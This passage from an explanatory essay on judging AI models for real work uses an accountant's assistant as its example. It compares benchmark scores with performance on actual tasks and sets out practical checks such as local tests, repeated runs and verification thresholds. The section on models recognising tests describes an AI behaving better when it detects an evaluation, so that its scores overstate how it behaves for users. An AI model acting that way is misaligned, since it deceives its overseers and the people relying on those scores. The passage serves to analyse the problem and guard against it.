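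The forecast's main assumption is that test requests and real requests come from the same source. It accounts for more requests but not for different kinds of requests, so it fails if attackers adapt or people find new uses for the model. It also requires a test large enough to include the start of the extreme tail, and a behaviour that the tester has already thought of and can recognise automatically. The longest forecast Jones and colleagues checked went from 100 requests to 500,000, a 5,000-fold increase, whereas a popular service handles millions of times as many requests as a typical test.

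An accountant can't use the method because it needs either token probabilities or hundreds of runs per request. A provider can, and it has real requests to work from. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on forecasting misaligned behaviour by simulating deployment with internal Codex traffic. That traffic should fit real use better than invented questions would, although OpenAI's employees may use Codex differently from its customers.

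### Whether the tests resemble the work

A precise score is of little use if the test doesn't measure the ability that matters to the user. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared benchmark scores with performance on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) gives three reasons why the two can differ. Benchmarks often compare models with earlier models rather than with people. They tend to include only tasks that are easy to grade. And companies sometimes train models specifically to do well on them.

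When Epoch judged models by the standards it applies to its own staff, the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), published in November 2026, reports that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. Leading the index therefore does not guarantee that a model can do this work as well as Epoch's staff.

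The index can also mislead people choosing between models, because one number covers many kinds of work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra beats Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on the overall index but loses by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A programmer who looked only at the overall figure would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

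A test made of professional tasks can have the same problem. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall despite weak results in software engineering, so a software company that followed the overall ranking might choose badly. For the accountant, even a lead in finance would be only modest evidence of how well a model handles filing deadlines.

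More trials can't correct for a test that overstates a model's accuracy on the user's work. If the test overstates it by *b* points and has a standard error of *e*, the typical total error is √(*b*² + *e*²). When *b* is 10 and *e* is 3, the total error is 10.4 points. Using a hundred times as many tasks of the same kind reduces the standard error to 0.3, but the total error is still 10 points. The larger test also looks much more authoritative, which may well make people trust it more.

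A published score has a further weakness, since outsiders can't confirm that the model a company serves is the one it tested.

### Models that can recognise a test

A test may also misrepresent ordinary use because the model can tell that it is being tested. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI reported in its November 2026 system card that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its score overstates how well it behaves for users.

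Suppose a model reports every obstacle in 99% of the jobs it recognises as tests and in 90% of other jobs. If it recognises two-thirds of the tests, its expected test score is 96%. Ten thousand tests would be enough to estimate this score to within a fraction of a point, but the rate in real use would still be 90%. The tester needs tests that are closer to real work, or observations of the work itself.

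Mowshowitz argues that evaluations will probably mislead more as models improve, so a new model that only matches its predecessor's alignment scores is probably less aligned. This claim goes further than the finding supports, because signs that a model recognised a test don't show how much its behaviour changed. Recognition is also likely to distort tests of behaviour more than tests of knowledge. A model that recognises a test can take more care to follow rules or admit a failure, but it can't produce a filing date that it doesn't know. The accountant can therefore rely more on a test of whether the assistant knows the deadlines than on a test of whether it admits that a bank statement is missing.

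### What works now

Users and companies can take four practical measures. The table shows how each addresses varying answers, changing models and hidden reasons.

| Measure | Varying answers | Changed models | Hidden reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests on one's own tasks | Estimate a success rate for each type of task | Reveal a change if someone reruns them after it | Can check one suspected cause, such as agreeing with the user |
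| Repeated runs | Show which tasks are unreliable | Help separate an update from chance | Don't expose a mistake that the model always makes |
| Checks of live output | Catch only the errors in the sample | Can reveal an unannounced change, after a delay | Show what went wrong, seldom why |
| Verification before use | Catches an error in this answer | Works whichever version replied | Makes the reasons less important |

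A well-designed local test can be small. The accountant's list of 59 questions should include more foreign deadlines than come up in practice, and some questions that suggest a wrong date. Because updates may be unannounced, the accountant should rerun the list on a schedule, say monthly, as well as after announcements. An unannounced change would then go untested for about two weeks on average.

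Running each question three times catches more errors than running it once but still misses many. If the assistant gets a question wrong a fifth of the time, three runs have a 49% chance of showing at least one error, and ten runs have an 89% chance. It makes sense to use the extra runs on questions where a mistake would be serious.

Checks of live output use real tasks, so they represent actual use and there is no test for the model to recognise. The checked answers have to be a random sample, because people who check only suspicious answers learn little about the plausible ones. The method suits organisations more than individuals. A firm whose staff ask 1,000 questions a day could check 5% of the answers and collect the 70 or so needed to detect a fall from 90% to 80% in a day and a half. An accountant who works alone, asks 20 questions a day and checks one of the answers would need 70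 working days, by which time the provider may have replaced the model again. Simple automatic checks, such as whether a date exists or a file has the right format, can cover every answer.

How much to verify should depend on what an error would cost. Abbas and colleagues express the cost of a request as

cost of running the model + cost of retries + cost of human review + Σ *p*ₖ*L*ₖ,

where *p*ₖ is the chance of a particular type of failure and *L*ₖ is the loss it would cause. For a single answer and a check that always catches the error, this means checking whenever *pL* exceeds the cost of the check.

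Suppose ten minutes of the accountant's time costs £10. After 20 correct answers in a row, a failure rate of 14% is still plausible, so a cautious accountant should check any answer that could cost more than about £70 if it were wrong. After 300 correct answers in a row, the threshold rises to £1,000, so the accountant can leave more answers unchecked. When a new version arrives, the threshold falls again until that version has its own record.

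Abbas and colleagues don't extend this calculation to severe harms such as a serious clinical error. Instead, they limit the probability of such harms, and no saving elsewhere can justify exceeding that limit. They also separate writing from acting, so an assistant may draft an explanation of a refund but can't issue the refund without a separate check. Similarly, the accountant could let the assistant fill in a tax return but require a person to approve it before it is filed.

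Verification works best when checking an answer takes much less time than producing it. Looking up a filing date takes ten minutes, but checking a reconciled ledger line by line may take as long as reconciling it. Having another model do the checking isn't a safe alternative, because two models can miss the same errors. On tasks like these, an accountant can check a random sample of the lines and all the large amounts, but has to accept some risk of errors in the rest.
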